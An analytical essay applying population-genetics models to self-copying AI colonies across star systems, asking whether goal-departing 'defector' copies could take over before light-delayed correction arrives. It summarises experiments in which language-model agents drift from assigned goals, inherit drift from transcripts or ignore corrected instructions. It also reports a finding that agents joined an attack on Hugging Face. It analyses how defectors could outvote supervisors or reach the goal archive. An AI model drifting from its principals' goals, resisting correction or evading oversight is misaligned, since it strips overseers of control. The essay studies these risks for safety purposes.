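# AI populations spread across star systems: island models, light-speed delay and the spread of defectors

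## Star systems as islands: the scenario and the terms it borrows

If an artificial intelligence (AI) system ever settles other stars, it will probably do so by copying itself. A probe arrives in a new star system, builds computers and loads them with the software that runs at home. Those copies make more copies, and some of the new colonies eventually send out their own probes. The system's makers intend every copy to pursue the same goal. Whether the copies would keep doing so is a question about inheritance in a scattered population. Population genetics, the study of how the shares of inherited types rise and fall, has for almost a century included theory about species that live on separate islands and exchange only a few migrants.

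Delays between star systems are far longer than in any island chain. Nothing travels faster than light, so a message to the nearest star takes about 4.2 years. A message across a local group of stars 100 light years wide takes 100 years, and one across the whole Galaxy takes about 100,000. A colony that reports trouble and waits for advice waits twice as long. The advice only helps if the copies at the far end act on it. If they don't, someone has to send a ship, which takes even longer than a message.

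Delays much shorter than those between stars may already be enough to loosen central control. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay on human institutions beyond Earth, starts from the 4 to 24 minutes that a signal needs to reach Mars and argues that jurisdiction weakens once the facts can change before instructions arrive. Its evidence is historical (couriers, sailing ships, chartered companies that ran half-sovereign territories an ocean away from their shareholders), and it considers only the Solar System. The delay to the nearest star is about 90,000 times the longest delay to Mars. The comparison with human empires is limited, however, because colonial governors had interests of their own from the start, whereas two copies of one AI system could agree on everything without communicating. Delay would make a disagreement between them hard to repair, but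 something else would have to cause it.

### What counts as a defector

A *copy* is one running instance of the AI system. A *colony* is all the copies in one star system; a biologist would call it a deme or an island. The *founding goal* is the goal specification that the makers meant every colony to carry, and a *faithful copy* is one that still acts on it. A *generation* is the average time before a new copy replaces a running one. Software has no natural generation time, so this could be a day or a thousand years.

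A *defector* is a copy that departs from the founding goal and passes the departure on to its own copies. Game theorists use the word for a player who declines to cooperate, but here it implies no game or motive. Both parts of the definition matter. Suppose, for example, that the founding goal is to build telescopes and share what they record with every other colony.

Suppose radiation damages the memory of one copy, which begins pointing its telescopes at nothing. If its neighbours shut it down and replace it with a sound copy before it has been copied, the fault was only a malfunction. If the colony uses the damaged copy as a template before anyone notices, that copy is a defector, even though the damage was accidental.

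Another colony, around a dim red star, discards the telescope designs it brought and builds infrared instruments instead. Its copies pass this habit on to their successors, so the change is heritable, but they are still faithful because they changed only their methods and kept the goal. An observer ten light years away may find it hard to tell a change of method from a change of goal, since it sees behaviour and has to guess at the reasons. If the goal is vaguely worded, there may be no distinction between the two.

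Updates are trickier. Suppose the founding system adds radio astronomy to the task, following a procedure set out in the founding goal, and broadcasts the change to everyone. Colony A, 10 light years away, receives it in year 10. Colony B, 50 light years away in the opposite direction, receives it in year 50. Between those years, the two colonies act on different instructions, though both are faithful. The update reaches B before any report of A's new behaviour can, because it travels directly from the founding system. But A is 60 light years from B, so it sees B following the old instructions until year 110. If A didn't allow for the lag, it would mistake B for a defector for a hundred years.

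### Selection, drift and fixation

Suppose that a colony does contain a defector. Selection and chance then decide what becomes of its line.

Selection changes the share of defectors systematically. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage defectors have over faithful copies in the number of copies they leave per generation. With *s* = 0.01, defectors leave 1 percent more copies each generation; with *s* = −0.01, they leave 1 percent fewer. In the telescope example, a defector that turns its raw material into more computers would have a positive *s*, while one that turns it into sculpture would have a negative *s*.

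Drift is random change in the shares of different types in a population. Blythe's *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* describes it as the fluctuation that comes from sampling a finite population to produce the next generation. If a colony of ten copies renews itself by picking templates at random, some copies may be picked twice and others never, so the share of each type changes by chance. These changes tend to be smaller in larger colonies. When defectors make up half of a colony of 100, chance typically moves their share by about 5 percentage points in one generation. In a colony of a million, it typically moves their share by about 0.05 points.

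Left alone, without new defectors or migrants, a colony ends up with every copy descended from a single lineage. That end state is *fixation*. The chance that a type reaches it has a compact formula, which Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived by treating the share of a type as a quantity that moves in many small random steps. Selection sets the average step and drift sets the spread, and Kimura solved for the probability that the share ends at 100 percent rather than at zero. He wrote out the simple cases for organisms with two copies of each gene, and noted that the general result also covers haploid organisms, which have one. The haploid form is the one that suits software. There the share *x* changes by *s* · *x*(1 − *x*) per generation on average, with variance *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of copies. A type that starts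 at share *p* then has the fixation probability

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A single new defector starts at *p* = 1/*N*, which gives

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

If *s* is small and positive and the colony is large, *u* is close to 2*s*. As *s* goes to zero, *u* goes to 1/*N*, because when no copy has an advantage, each of the *N* copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. The table shows the formula's results for a colony of a million copies and a colony of a hundred.

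| Selection coefficient of the defector | Chance of fixation, N = 1,000,000 | Chance of fixation, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 (about 1 in 50) | 0.0229 (about 1 in 44) |
| 0 | 0.000001 (1 in a million) | 0.01 (1 in 100) |
| −0.01 | about 10^(−8688) | 0.0032 (about 1 in 316) |

Even a favoured defector usually fails, because it starts as a single copy that can easily vanish before its 1 percent advantage has much effect. But these failures don't protect a colony for long if defectors keep appearing. With 50 separate origins, each with the 1-in-50 chance from the table, the probability that at least one line takes over is about 63 percent.

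The bottom row shows that a defector at a 1 percent disadvantage has effectively zero chance of taking over a colony of a million. In a colony of a hundred, its chance is about a third of a neutral defector's. Roughly, luck can override selection when the magnitude of *s* is less than 1/*N*. A new colony, with a handful of copies running on whatever the probe could build, is therefore where a self-defeating departure from the goal could win.

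These figures assume that *s* is constant, but in a real colony it might vary as resources and tasks changed. Kimura also studied this case. If a type's average advantage is only a tenth of the variance of that advantage from generation to generation, it has about a 3 percent chance of taking over a very large population from a starting share of 1 percent. With a steady advantage, the same type would almost certainly take over, because it would already be present in a great many individuals. So a defector that does well on average can still lose, in a colony of any size, if its advantage varies enough.

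### Islands, stepping stones and patches

The simplest way to join many colonies together is the island model, which goes back to the American geneticist Sewall Wright's *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). *Estimating gene flow in island populations* describes the model as a set of semi-isolated populations of fixed size that receive immigrants at a constant rate. Here the migration rate, *m*, is the fraction of a colony's copies replaced each generation by copies from elsewhere. If defectors make up a share *x* of the colony and *y* of the immigrants, their share in the next generation, before selection and drift act, is (1 − *m*)*x* + *my*.

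Two versions of the island model are in common use, and *An allele-sharing, moment-based estimator of global, population-specific and population-pair FST* defines both. In the continent-island version, all immigrants come from one very large source. In the finite island version, there are *r* populations, and each draws a fraction *m*/(*r* − 1) of its members from each of the others. The continent-island version fits a founding system that keeps sending out faithful copies. If every immigrant is faithful, immigrants make up a fraction *m* = 0.001 of a colony each generation, and defectors have no advantage, then the defectors' average share of the colony halves in about 693 generations. The finite island version fits a settlement with no central source, where colonies make most of their own copies and take in a few from all the others.

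The island model also shows how little migration is needed to keep populations similar. Biologists measure divergence between populations with F_ST, which runs from 0 when all have the same mix of types to 1 when each has only one type, but not all have the same one. For haploid populations, F_ST settles near 1/(1 + 2*Nm*), where *Nm* is the number of immigrants per generation. One immigrant copy per generation brings F_ST down to about a third, and ten bring it below 0.05, whether the colony has a thousand copies or a billion. The formula assumes that selection plays no part, so it covers only divergence by chance.

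The island model treats every island as equally far from every other, an assumption that fits few natural situations, if any, according to *The spread of incompatibility-inducing parasites in sub-divided host populations*. The paper's simulations follow a parasite through 1,800 hosts, first in an island model and then in groups on a circle where only neighbours exchange migrants. In both, more migration made invasion rarer and groups of middling size were the easiest to invade, but the actual frequencies differed. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to apply the island model to stars, though a ring of small host groups is very different from a galaxy.

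The stepping-stone model adds geography by placing populations on a regular grid. Kimura proposed it in 1953 and worked it out with the mathematician George Weiss in 1964; Felsenstein (2014), in *Covariation of gene frequencies in a stepping-stone lattice of populations*, credits Gustave Malécot with the same idea independently. In Felsenstein's one-dimensional version, a parent comes from the same population with probability 1 − *m*, from the left-hand neighbour with probability *m*/2 and from the right-hand neighbour with probability *m*/2, except at the ends of the line, where there is only one neighbour. Applied to stars, the model captures how colonies deal mainly with their neighbours, so a new type has to cross the space in between to reach distant colonies.

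How alike two colonies are then depends on the distance between them and the number of dimensions in which the colonies are spread out. In *A mathematical analysis of the stepping stone model of genetic correlation*, Weiss and Kimura calculated the correlation between the mixes of types in any two colonies of an infinite grid. At long range, the correlation falls off exponentially with distance along a line, as an exponential divided by the square root of the distance on a plane, and faster still in three dimensions. Occasional long jumps don't change this pattern if they are rare enough. Weiss and Kimura had microorganisms in the ocean in mind for the three-dimensional case, but it also suits stars, at least within a region smaller than the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, which is roughly a thousand light years. Beyond that, the settlement spreads sideways and behaves more like a plane.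 Their calculation leaves out selection and describes only the equilibrium. They explicitly set aside how long a type takes to spread, which matters most to a colony waiting for correction.

In both models colonies last for ever. The ecologist Richard Levins dropped that assumption in 1969 with a model of patches of habitat that empty and refill. Let *p* now stand for the fraction of habitable star systems that hold a colony. Each colony dies at rate *e*. Each would found new colonies at rate *c* if every other system were free, but some of its probes reach systems that already have a colony, so only the fraction 1 − *p* of its attempts count. This gives

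dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep.

Here *c* is a founding rate and not the speed of light, and *e* is a death rate and not the constant 2.718… in Kimura's formula. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the equilibrium

p* = 1 − e/c,

provided that *c* is larger than *e*. Otherwise colonies die faster than they can found replacements, and the settlement disappears. To put invented numbers to it: if a colony lasts 10,000 years on average and would found a new one every 2,500 years given free room, then *e*/*c* is a quarter, and three-quarters of the habitable systems are occupied at any time. Which ones they are keeps changing.

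Levins's model captures turnover, in which a colony dies from an accident or a war and another colony's probe may later restart it. In its basic form it has only one type of occupant, so it does not distinguish a faithful colony from one that defectors hold. Like the island model, it also leaves out distance, which is a serious omission for stars. With the numbers above, the settlement recovers from a disturbance over about 3,300 years, while light takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. The equation could therefore describe a cluster that ships cross in a few centuries, but not the Galaxy as a whole. The island and stepping-stone models leave out travel time too. In each, a migrant that leaves in one generation has arrived by the next, whereas a copy that travels between stars arrives with the beliefs its home colony held years or centuries earlier.

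### Two questions and an analogy

The scenario raises two questions. The first is whether defectors can take over a single isolated colony before correction arrives. *Correction* means any act that returns a colony to the founding goal, whether by instruction, by replacing copies or by force. *Correction time* runs from the first defector to effective correction and includes detection, the signal's journey, the decision and any physical voyage. The second question is whether the death of colonies and their refounding by later colonists favours defectors or removes them in a *metapopulation*, a set of colonies linked by migration. The economist Robin Hanson's prediction of selection among interstellar colonists bears on this second question.

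No published study appears to apply these models to AI colonies. The application is an analogy, and its premises need testing one by one.

In principle, the mathematics can legitimately be used outside biology. Blythe applies it to language change, with utterances in place of organisms, speakers in place of islands and conversations in place of migration. The equations apply because the copying process has the same structure. If drift alone were at work, a change that took a few days to settle in a small clique would need several hundred years to cross a modest society. Yet new dialects have formed within one or two human generations, which Blythe says makes it tempting to bring in selection. Linguists can test the model against recordings and historical records, but there are no star colonies to test it against.

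Island models have problems even in biology. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) criticised the common practice of estimating the number of migrants from F_ST, because the underlying island model makes unrealistic assumptions. According to Pedersen's summary of the paper, these include no selection and no mutation. Those two assumptions suit AI colonies poorly, because selection and new departures from the goal, the counterpart of mutation, are the processes at issue.

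Other premises are specific to software. *N* should count only the copies that can serve as templates for others. If a colony makes every new copy from one guarded master file, its population in Kimura's formula is one, even with a billion copies running, and anything that happens to the master affects them all. Unlike a mutant gene, a defector might also be able to plan. It could behave faithfully until its line was numerous enough to be safe, in which case *s* would depend on what the defectors expected from their neighbours.

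The scenario first assumes that defectors exist. Selection and drift can act only on heritable differences, but some writers on the far future hold that a digital system can preserve its goals exactly.

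## Whether exact copying and local checks leave any defectors

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, points out that the need for heritable differences follows from Price's equation. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in the average of a characteristic equal to the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and it is zero if either doesn't vary. For a colony in which defectors make up a share *x*, the covariance is about *s* · *x*(1 − *x*), which is also the average step in Kimura's formula. If *x* is zero, the covariance is zero however large *s* would be, so selection can't change the share of defectors.

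Yudkowsky was writing about tiny machines that build copies of themselves. If designers encrypt the building instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles the whole text, a machine with damaged instructions has nothing usable to pass on. A machine with a damaged arm still passes on intact instructions. He allowed for one exception, an arm fault that causes the same fault in the next machine's arm, but he expected such faults to affect the rate of copying very little. Complex adaptations would therefore not evolve.

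A commenter replied that a harmful change needn't be complex. If a mutation disables the circuit that stops a machine from replicating, a single step of selection can spread that mutation. This reply is stronger for AI colonies than for Yudkowsky's machines, because a defector needs no new machinery if it loses the founding goal but can still copy itself.

### The case for lasting goals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a digital institution could prevent even that. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would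 build such institutions.

They first argue that a written record of a goal becomes inadequate when circumstances change, because nobody can ask its writers what they would have said. An institution with AGI could store whole minds instead. In the telescope example, the makers would question one copy at length about what counts as a telescope and what counts as sharing, then archive it. Whenever a colony met an unclear case, it would start that copy afresh, describe the case and follow its ruling.

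Error correction lets the archive survive small hardware faults, and backups at many sites let it survive fires and earthquakes.

Working copies are harder to control than archived ones because they act in the world and learn from it. Forethought proposes often resetting them to a state that other copies have tested thoroughly. If a job needs long experience, copies with less exposure to it would supervise the experienced copy and veto dangerous actions. Giving the same decision to many copies with slightly different backgrounds could let the majority outvote random deviations. All of these checks work within a single colony, so none has to wait for a signal from another star.

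According to the report's section on astronomical stability, a civilisation that only wanted to outlive Earth could stay in a few neighbouring systems, with a few years' delay between them. One that filled the Galaxy would lose contact between its more distant parts, but Forethought considers this "perfectly consistent with lock-in", its term for a state in which important features of the long-run future are settled. If every expedition has stable values, each colony can stay true to the original without hearing from the rest. If colonies that meet again after a long separation have developed different procedures, they could settle the differences with perfectly preserved algorithms specified in advance. The section is brief, citing Shulman's 2012 argument in support and Hanson's 1998 paper for the opposite view.

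On this argument, distance is harmless if values are already stable. The section gives no separate reason to think that they are, so the argument depends on the archive and the local checks. The authors call the argument about preserving information solid and the one about keeping AI systems aligned "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation there could stop changing. A settlement can't do that while it is spreading, because each colony has to learn about a star and planets that nobody has visited before.

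### Storing the goal five times

Suppose a colony's archive stores five copies of each bit of the founding goal and once a day resets all five to the majority value. Let *p* be the chance that one copy flips between repairs. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of this is about 10*p*³. For *p* = 10^(−9), that is 10^(−26). With three copies instead of five, two flips would be enough, and the chance would be about 3*p*², or 3 × 10^(−18).

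The online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* contains a worked example. A reader asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years with 99 percent probability. The reply, which the report now links to, took an error rate for ordinary computer memory of 1.5 × 10^(−11) per bit per day:

- A single version of a bit has a 0.4 percent chance of lasting the billion years.
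- With three versions of every bit, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors.
- With five, it has a 99.99 percent chance of coming through without any.

Backups at separate sites protect against larger accidents. If each of five sites has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day, and the institution replaces a failed site within a day, there is a 99.96 percent chance that at least one is working at all times. Keeping five versions at each of five sites takes 25 times the storage of a single copy.

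A large settlement multiplies the risk, but adding versions easily offsets this because it raises the exponent in the formula. Suppose a million colonies each keep a petabyte in this way. With five versions, about a hundred wrong bits would appear across the settlement over a billion years, but with seven the expected number falls to about 5 × 10^(−9).

The same approach works for computation. A machine can run each part of a calculation several times on different hardware and pass on the most common answer. According to Forethought, a calculation of *w* steps then takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps, which is feasible even for enormous calculations.

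Participants in the discussion also asked whether a civilisation that gave 24/25 of its storage to redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. The reply was that protecting every bit so heavily would be a serious handicap, but protecting a few crucial files would take little storage. Errors might also split a civilisation into squabbling factions that a united enemy could conquer, so even an institution that didn't care about its values would have reason to prevent errors. This seems right for storage, but supervision takes up the time of working copies, and a colony that skimped on it could put that time into growth.

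The formula also assumes that errors in each version are independent, so it leaves out anything that damages several versions at once. A meteor can destroy five versions stored in one building. Memory chips from one factory may share a defect, and a bug in the program that counts the votes may write the same wrong value to all five versions. If a shared cause like these has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of striking between repairs, it is 100 trillion times as likely as three independent flips.

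Forethought replies that events on this scale are rare and tend to be noticeable, because people see the accident or the system breaks down at once. The institution can then restore what it lost from another site. This answers the meteor well, but it is a weaker answer to the bug in the counting program, which might leave everything running smoothly. The formula also leaves out deliberate tampering. Forethought acknowledges that its baseline stability holds except against worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts Forethought's argument about storage and looks for ways to break a lock-in that turns out badly. One proposal is to inject random noise into the running system. A defector with access to the archive could do something similar or rewrite the goal.

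Some critics think the approach confuses data with behaviour. In an exchange on *The Control Problem*, one participant imagines an AI system with enough error-correcting codes to keep its copies uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. The other objects that codes can't provide that protection across a system's different levels. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* raises the problem of a regress, because the corrector's own errors need a corrector, and so on. Redundancy stops the regress for hardware, where five copies of a bit can check one another without a sixth to check them, but it can't do so for judgement if all the judges reason in the same way.

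### Learning and resets

A copy's goal can change even if no bit flips by accident. Forethought concedes that error correction doesn't protect against unpredictable changes that arise when a system processes data correctly. To be useful, a copy has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goal is a separate file that learning never touches, storing the file safely is enough. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI system's goal is like that, new experience might sometimes shift it. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates research on uncontrollable AI at the training programme AI Safety Camp, similarly asks whether people who rely on error-correcting codes count the variation that enters through learning, which amounts to a change of code that a system can copy.

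A goal can also shift because its concepts change. Suppose a colony's founding goal mentions telescopes, and the colony later learns to study distant stars by detecting particles that pass through its planet, with no lens or dish. Some copies count the detector as a telescope and others don't. The archived goal is unchanged, but the two groups now act on it differently, and each can teach its interpretation to its successors.

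Resets are a strong defense against drift. A copy that has drifted is a defector only if it passes the drift on. If the colony makes every new copy from the archive and regularly returns old ones to the archived state, drift produces malfunctions but no defectors. Resets erase what a working copy has learned, and new copies don't inherit it, much as changes to an animal's muscles don't reach its offspring.

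The colony would also lose useful knowledge by resetting its systems. Forethought admits that an institution that constantly reset every system could not act competently. A colony would presumably keep maps, manuals and logs, and a freshly reset copy would read them before starting work, so it might pick up some of the earlier drift from the logs.

As a further safeguard, an institution could start many copies of the same archived judge and give each the evidence in a different order. If their rulings differed, it would know that something irrelevant was affecting them, and it could choose an option that was safe if not ideal. It could also keep troublesome arguments away from its systems altogether or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technological progress.

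One participant in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* questioned this last resort, doubting that anyone could build a filter that caught all the reasoning that might exploit a flaw, and pointing out that new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it. The reply was that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative", with most of its AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none doing anything resembling ethics, though this seemed like a bad idea. The critic then argued that if the only way to lock in a goal throws away 99 percent of what the future could be worth, that loss matters more than the fact that it can be done. For colonies, the loss would include some of their ability to settle new systems, so a settlement strict enough to rule out drift might not spread very far.

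### Drift in present-day agents

Experiments on language models suggest how learned context can pull an agent away from its goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions set a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The agent then received emails and news items that pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to switch. A drift score from 0 to 1, averaged over 20 random variations, measured how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal than it had in a run without pressure.

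When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to limit emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Telling the agents to pursue that goal alone reduced drift significantly. In a harder test, agents first had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. All four models drifted to some degree at some point in the experiments.

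Imitation was the likely cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they filled the history with examples of meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. They call this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

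Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which held to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under pressure. They then had the same models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its transcript presented as their own history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in reasoning mode, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal, and in a harder version only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. These models don't share GPT-4o mini's weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, so the drift reached them through the transcript. Drift might get past a reset the same way.

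Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow a corrected instruction. They let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to demand low emissions and left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched at once. A colony that receives a new instruction after a thousand years of acting on the old one could have the same difficulty.

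None of this gives a rate that could be applied to a colony, because the goals were a few sentences of instructions, the runs were short and the pressure was deliberate. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the setting. But the experiments do show that copying a system exactly doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will be the same. Drift can also spread through messages between agents working at the same time, without being inherited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

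### Supervisors with the same blind spots

Supervision inside a colony can be fast, and it can select against defectors as a breeder selects against unwanted traits. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, makes this comparison with domestication and argues that even ruthless competition need not favour selfish systems if intelligent planners choose which ones reproduce. It also agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision, in truly Darwinian competition, could be gravely dangerous. The planners in a colony would be other copies of the same system, so they would have to be sound themselves.

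Local checks catch far fewer defectors when supervisors share a blind spot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a colony of a million copies produces 1,000 departures from the original a year that would become heritable if nobody caught them. Four supervisors check each case, and each misses one departure in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, all four miss the same departure once in a trillion cases, and the colony gets one defector in a billion years on average. Now suppose that 1 percent of each supervisor's misses come from a blind spot that all four share. All four then miss about one departure in 100,000, and the colony gets a defector about every century. A fifth supervisor with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

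One participant in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* gives a hypothetical example of such a blind spot. A civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as it can, and one of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new design that yields twice as much pleasure for the same resources. The argument actually exploits a flaw in how all the systems reason, and the new design produces something else. More reviewers wouldn't help, because they would all find the argument convincing. The respondent grants that any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values faces an open question about how reliable that thinking is. But it could repeat the reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review it, and the respondent guesses that a competent civilisation that aimed at correctness would probably succeed.

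Forethought gives a more specific answer, proposing that supervisors should know less than the copies they supervise. A supervisor that has never encountered the corrupting argument may still be sound, even if hearing it would corrupt the supervisor too. It could use tools that read the other copy's internal workings to watch for changes in that copy's goals, without following the reasoning that caused the changes. It is uncertain how well such tools would work, as Forethought acknowledges. A supervisor that knows very little about a job may also fail to recognise a harmful action.

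Another weakness of voting is that it enforces the majority's goal, whatever that is. Suppose a colony picks five copies at random to judge each case. If 10 percent of all copies are defectors, they hold a majority on about 0.9 percent of the panels. If 90 percent are defectors, they hold a majority on about 99.1 percent, and the panels correct the faithful copies instead. Voting therefore works well against defectors while they are rare but protects them once they are common. Votes between whole colonies would have the same weakness.

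Forethought anticipates part of this problem. It suggests that if testers are themselves at risk from the material they examine, a few who suspect that something has gone wrong could raise the alarm and have everyone reset, including the testers. The faithful copies then don't need a majority. Defectors could raise false alarms too, but a false alarm would only return the colony to the archived goal and lose it some knowledge. The alarm system has an advantage over voting as long as a minority can trigger the reset and the defectors haven't already reached the archive, which a large lineage of defectors would have every reason to attempt.

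### Rules agreed before departure

Some of the local checks were designed to work with a centre. For a complex goal, Forethought would prefer one central source to interpret it, with supervisors everywhere else checking that copies intend to follow that source. The centre could put a lot of effort into getting the interpretation right, and copies could ask it about unfamiliar cases. Forethought notes that this arrangement is possible only as far as communication allows, and gives the speed of light over interstellar distances as an example of the limit. If different parts of an institution keep their own versions of its values, Forethought thinks those versions are more likely to differ slightly, which could lead to conflict. Star colonies are in that position because they have to interpret the goal themselves while they wait for the centre's answer.

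Rules fixed in advance are supposed to take the place of a central authority, and they should work well between faithful colonies. Suppose two such colonies have built incompatible systems for sharing telescope records, and the founding goal includes a rule that the one used first prevails in such cases. Both colonies accept the rule, so they compare dates and one of them rebuilds, without needing to hear from the founding star system.

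The same rule can't constrain a defector that no longer cares about the founding goal, because it could forge the date or ignore the result. Even between faithful colonies, a rule written at departure may not cover a dispute that arises half a million years later. The colonies would have to use judgement to extend it, and their judgement may already have diverged. These rules can settle honest differences of method, but checks are still needed to keep each colony faithful.

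### A flaw that every copy carries

If the system that leaves home already has a subtly wrong goal, exact copying and error correction preserve that goal as well as they would have preserved the right one. Forethought acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system a chosen goal reliably, but considers the problem probably soluble given enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods and would only need systems of about human ability. If the makers launch before solving it, every colony starts with the wrong goal.

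Population geneticists would call this a trait fixed from the start. No colony has non-defecting copies that could replace the defectors, so selection has no variation to act on. A commenter on *Nature abhors an immutable replicator* finds this the most frightening feature of error-correcting codes, because the copies of a misaligned AI system would never diverge, and natural selection could never undo the mistake of releasing it.

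A flaw may also stay hidden until something triggers it. Tests before launch can only cover inputs testers can produce. Forethought notes that some inputs are easy to recognise but very hard to generate, and that others would take too long to simulate, so a system could behave badly only on those inputs. It proposes closer supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools that inspect the system's internals. A new star system might supply many such inputs, and the supervisors there would have the same flaw.

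Suppose all colonies run identical copies, which would abandon the founding goal under some rare condition that only one colony in a thousand meets. To an observer, the few defections would look like ordinary variation. The usual remedy is to replace the defectors with faithful copies from a sound neighbour. That would fail here because every neighbour's copies have the same flaw, so the replacements would meet the same condition and defect too.

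### How often defectors arise

A failure that is very rare in one colony can be common across a large settlement. Suppose each colony produces a defector once in a billion years on average. A settlement of a million colonies then produces one every 1,000 years on average. If 2 percent of defector lines become established, as with the 1 percent advantage in the earlier table, the settlement gains an established line about every 50,000 years. The table repeats this illustrative calculation for safer colonies.

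| Average wait for a defector in one colony | Average wait in a settlement of a million colonies | Average wait for a defector that becomes established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 1 trillion years | 1 million years | 50 million years |
| 1 quadrillion years | 1 billion years | 50 billion years |

Over a million years, the settlement in the first row would produce about 1,000 defectors and 20 established lines. That is an average of one established line every 50,000 years, half the time light takes to cross the Galaxy. For the settlement to have a 99 percent chance of going a billion years without an established line, each colony would have to average no more than one defector in about two quadrillion years.

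Hardware errors could plausibly be that rare, since each extra pair of stored versions lowers the error rate by many orders of magnitude. No comparably effective safeguard is known for learning or for shared blind spots, where another copy of the same supervisor may help very little. Forethought expects different contexts and histories to leave slight variation among AI systems, and argues that supervision and resets could reduce it further. Across a million colonies, even slight variation in each can still produce a steady supply of defectors.

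It would also be hard to prove that a colony was safe enough. To be 95 percent confident that defectors arise less than once per billion colony-years, an observer would need about three billion colony-years without a defector, for instance by watching a million colonies for 3,000 years. Simulated tests could run faster, but they would leave out whatever the testers couldn't think of or generate.

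These calculations treat defections as separate accidents at a constant rate. A hidden flaw with a common trigger might instead cause no defections for 100,000 years and then thousands within a short time, a pattern that an average rate would describe very poorly.

The 2 percent is as uncertain as the rate. If defectors have no advantage and each colony has a million copies, the wait in the first row grows from 50,000 years to a billion. The 2 percent also assumes that nobody intervenes while the line is still small. Whether that holds depends on how long a takeover takes compared with the correction time.

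## Whether a defector can take over a colony before correction arrives

Suppose a defector has just appeared in a colony of *N* copies. Its line spreads at a rate that depends on how often the colony makes new copies, while the time until help arrives depends mostly on the distance to the helpers.

### How long a takeover takes

If each defector leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one that a faithful copy leaves, the ratio of defectors to faithful copies grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. It starts at 1 to *N* − 1. Park, Simon and Krug (2009), in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*, treat the takeover as complete once the ratio is *N* − 1 to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of (*N* − 1)², which takes

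t = 2 ln(N − 1) / ln(1 + s) ≈ (2/s) ln N

generations, where ln is the natural logarithm and the approximation holds for small *s* and large *N*. For a colony of a million copies and *s* = 0.01, this is about 2,760 generations.

The ratio grows steadily, but the defectors' share of the colony doesn't. In this example they need about 920 generations to reach 1 percent, another 920 to go from 1 percent to 99 percent, and 920 more to replace the rest. The takeover is therefore hard to see during its first third, and by the last third only about 1 percent of the colony is left to save.

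This calculation leaves out the luck that kills most favoured lines while they are small. Those that survive have usually had a good start, and Park and colleagues note that such a line grows as if it had begun with about 1/(2*s*) copies. Here that is 50 copies instead of one. Counting only the survivors therefore gives a shorter time. Expressions that Whitehead, Wilke and colleagues (2008), in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*, derived for haploid organisms together give

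t ≈ (2/s)(ln 2Ns + 0.58),

or about 2,100 generations in the example. The simpler figure of 2,760 is thus somewhat generous to whoever is sending the correction. Individual takeovers also differ. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* finds that the time can vary substantially even in very large populations. A rough calculation for this colony gives a standard deviation of about 180 generations.

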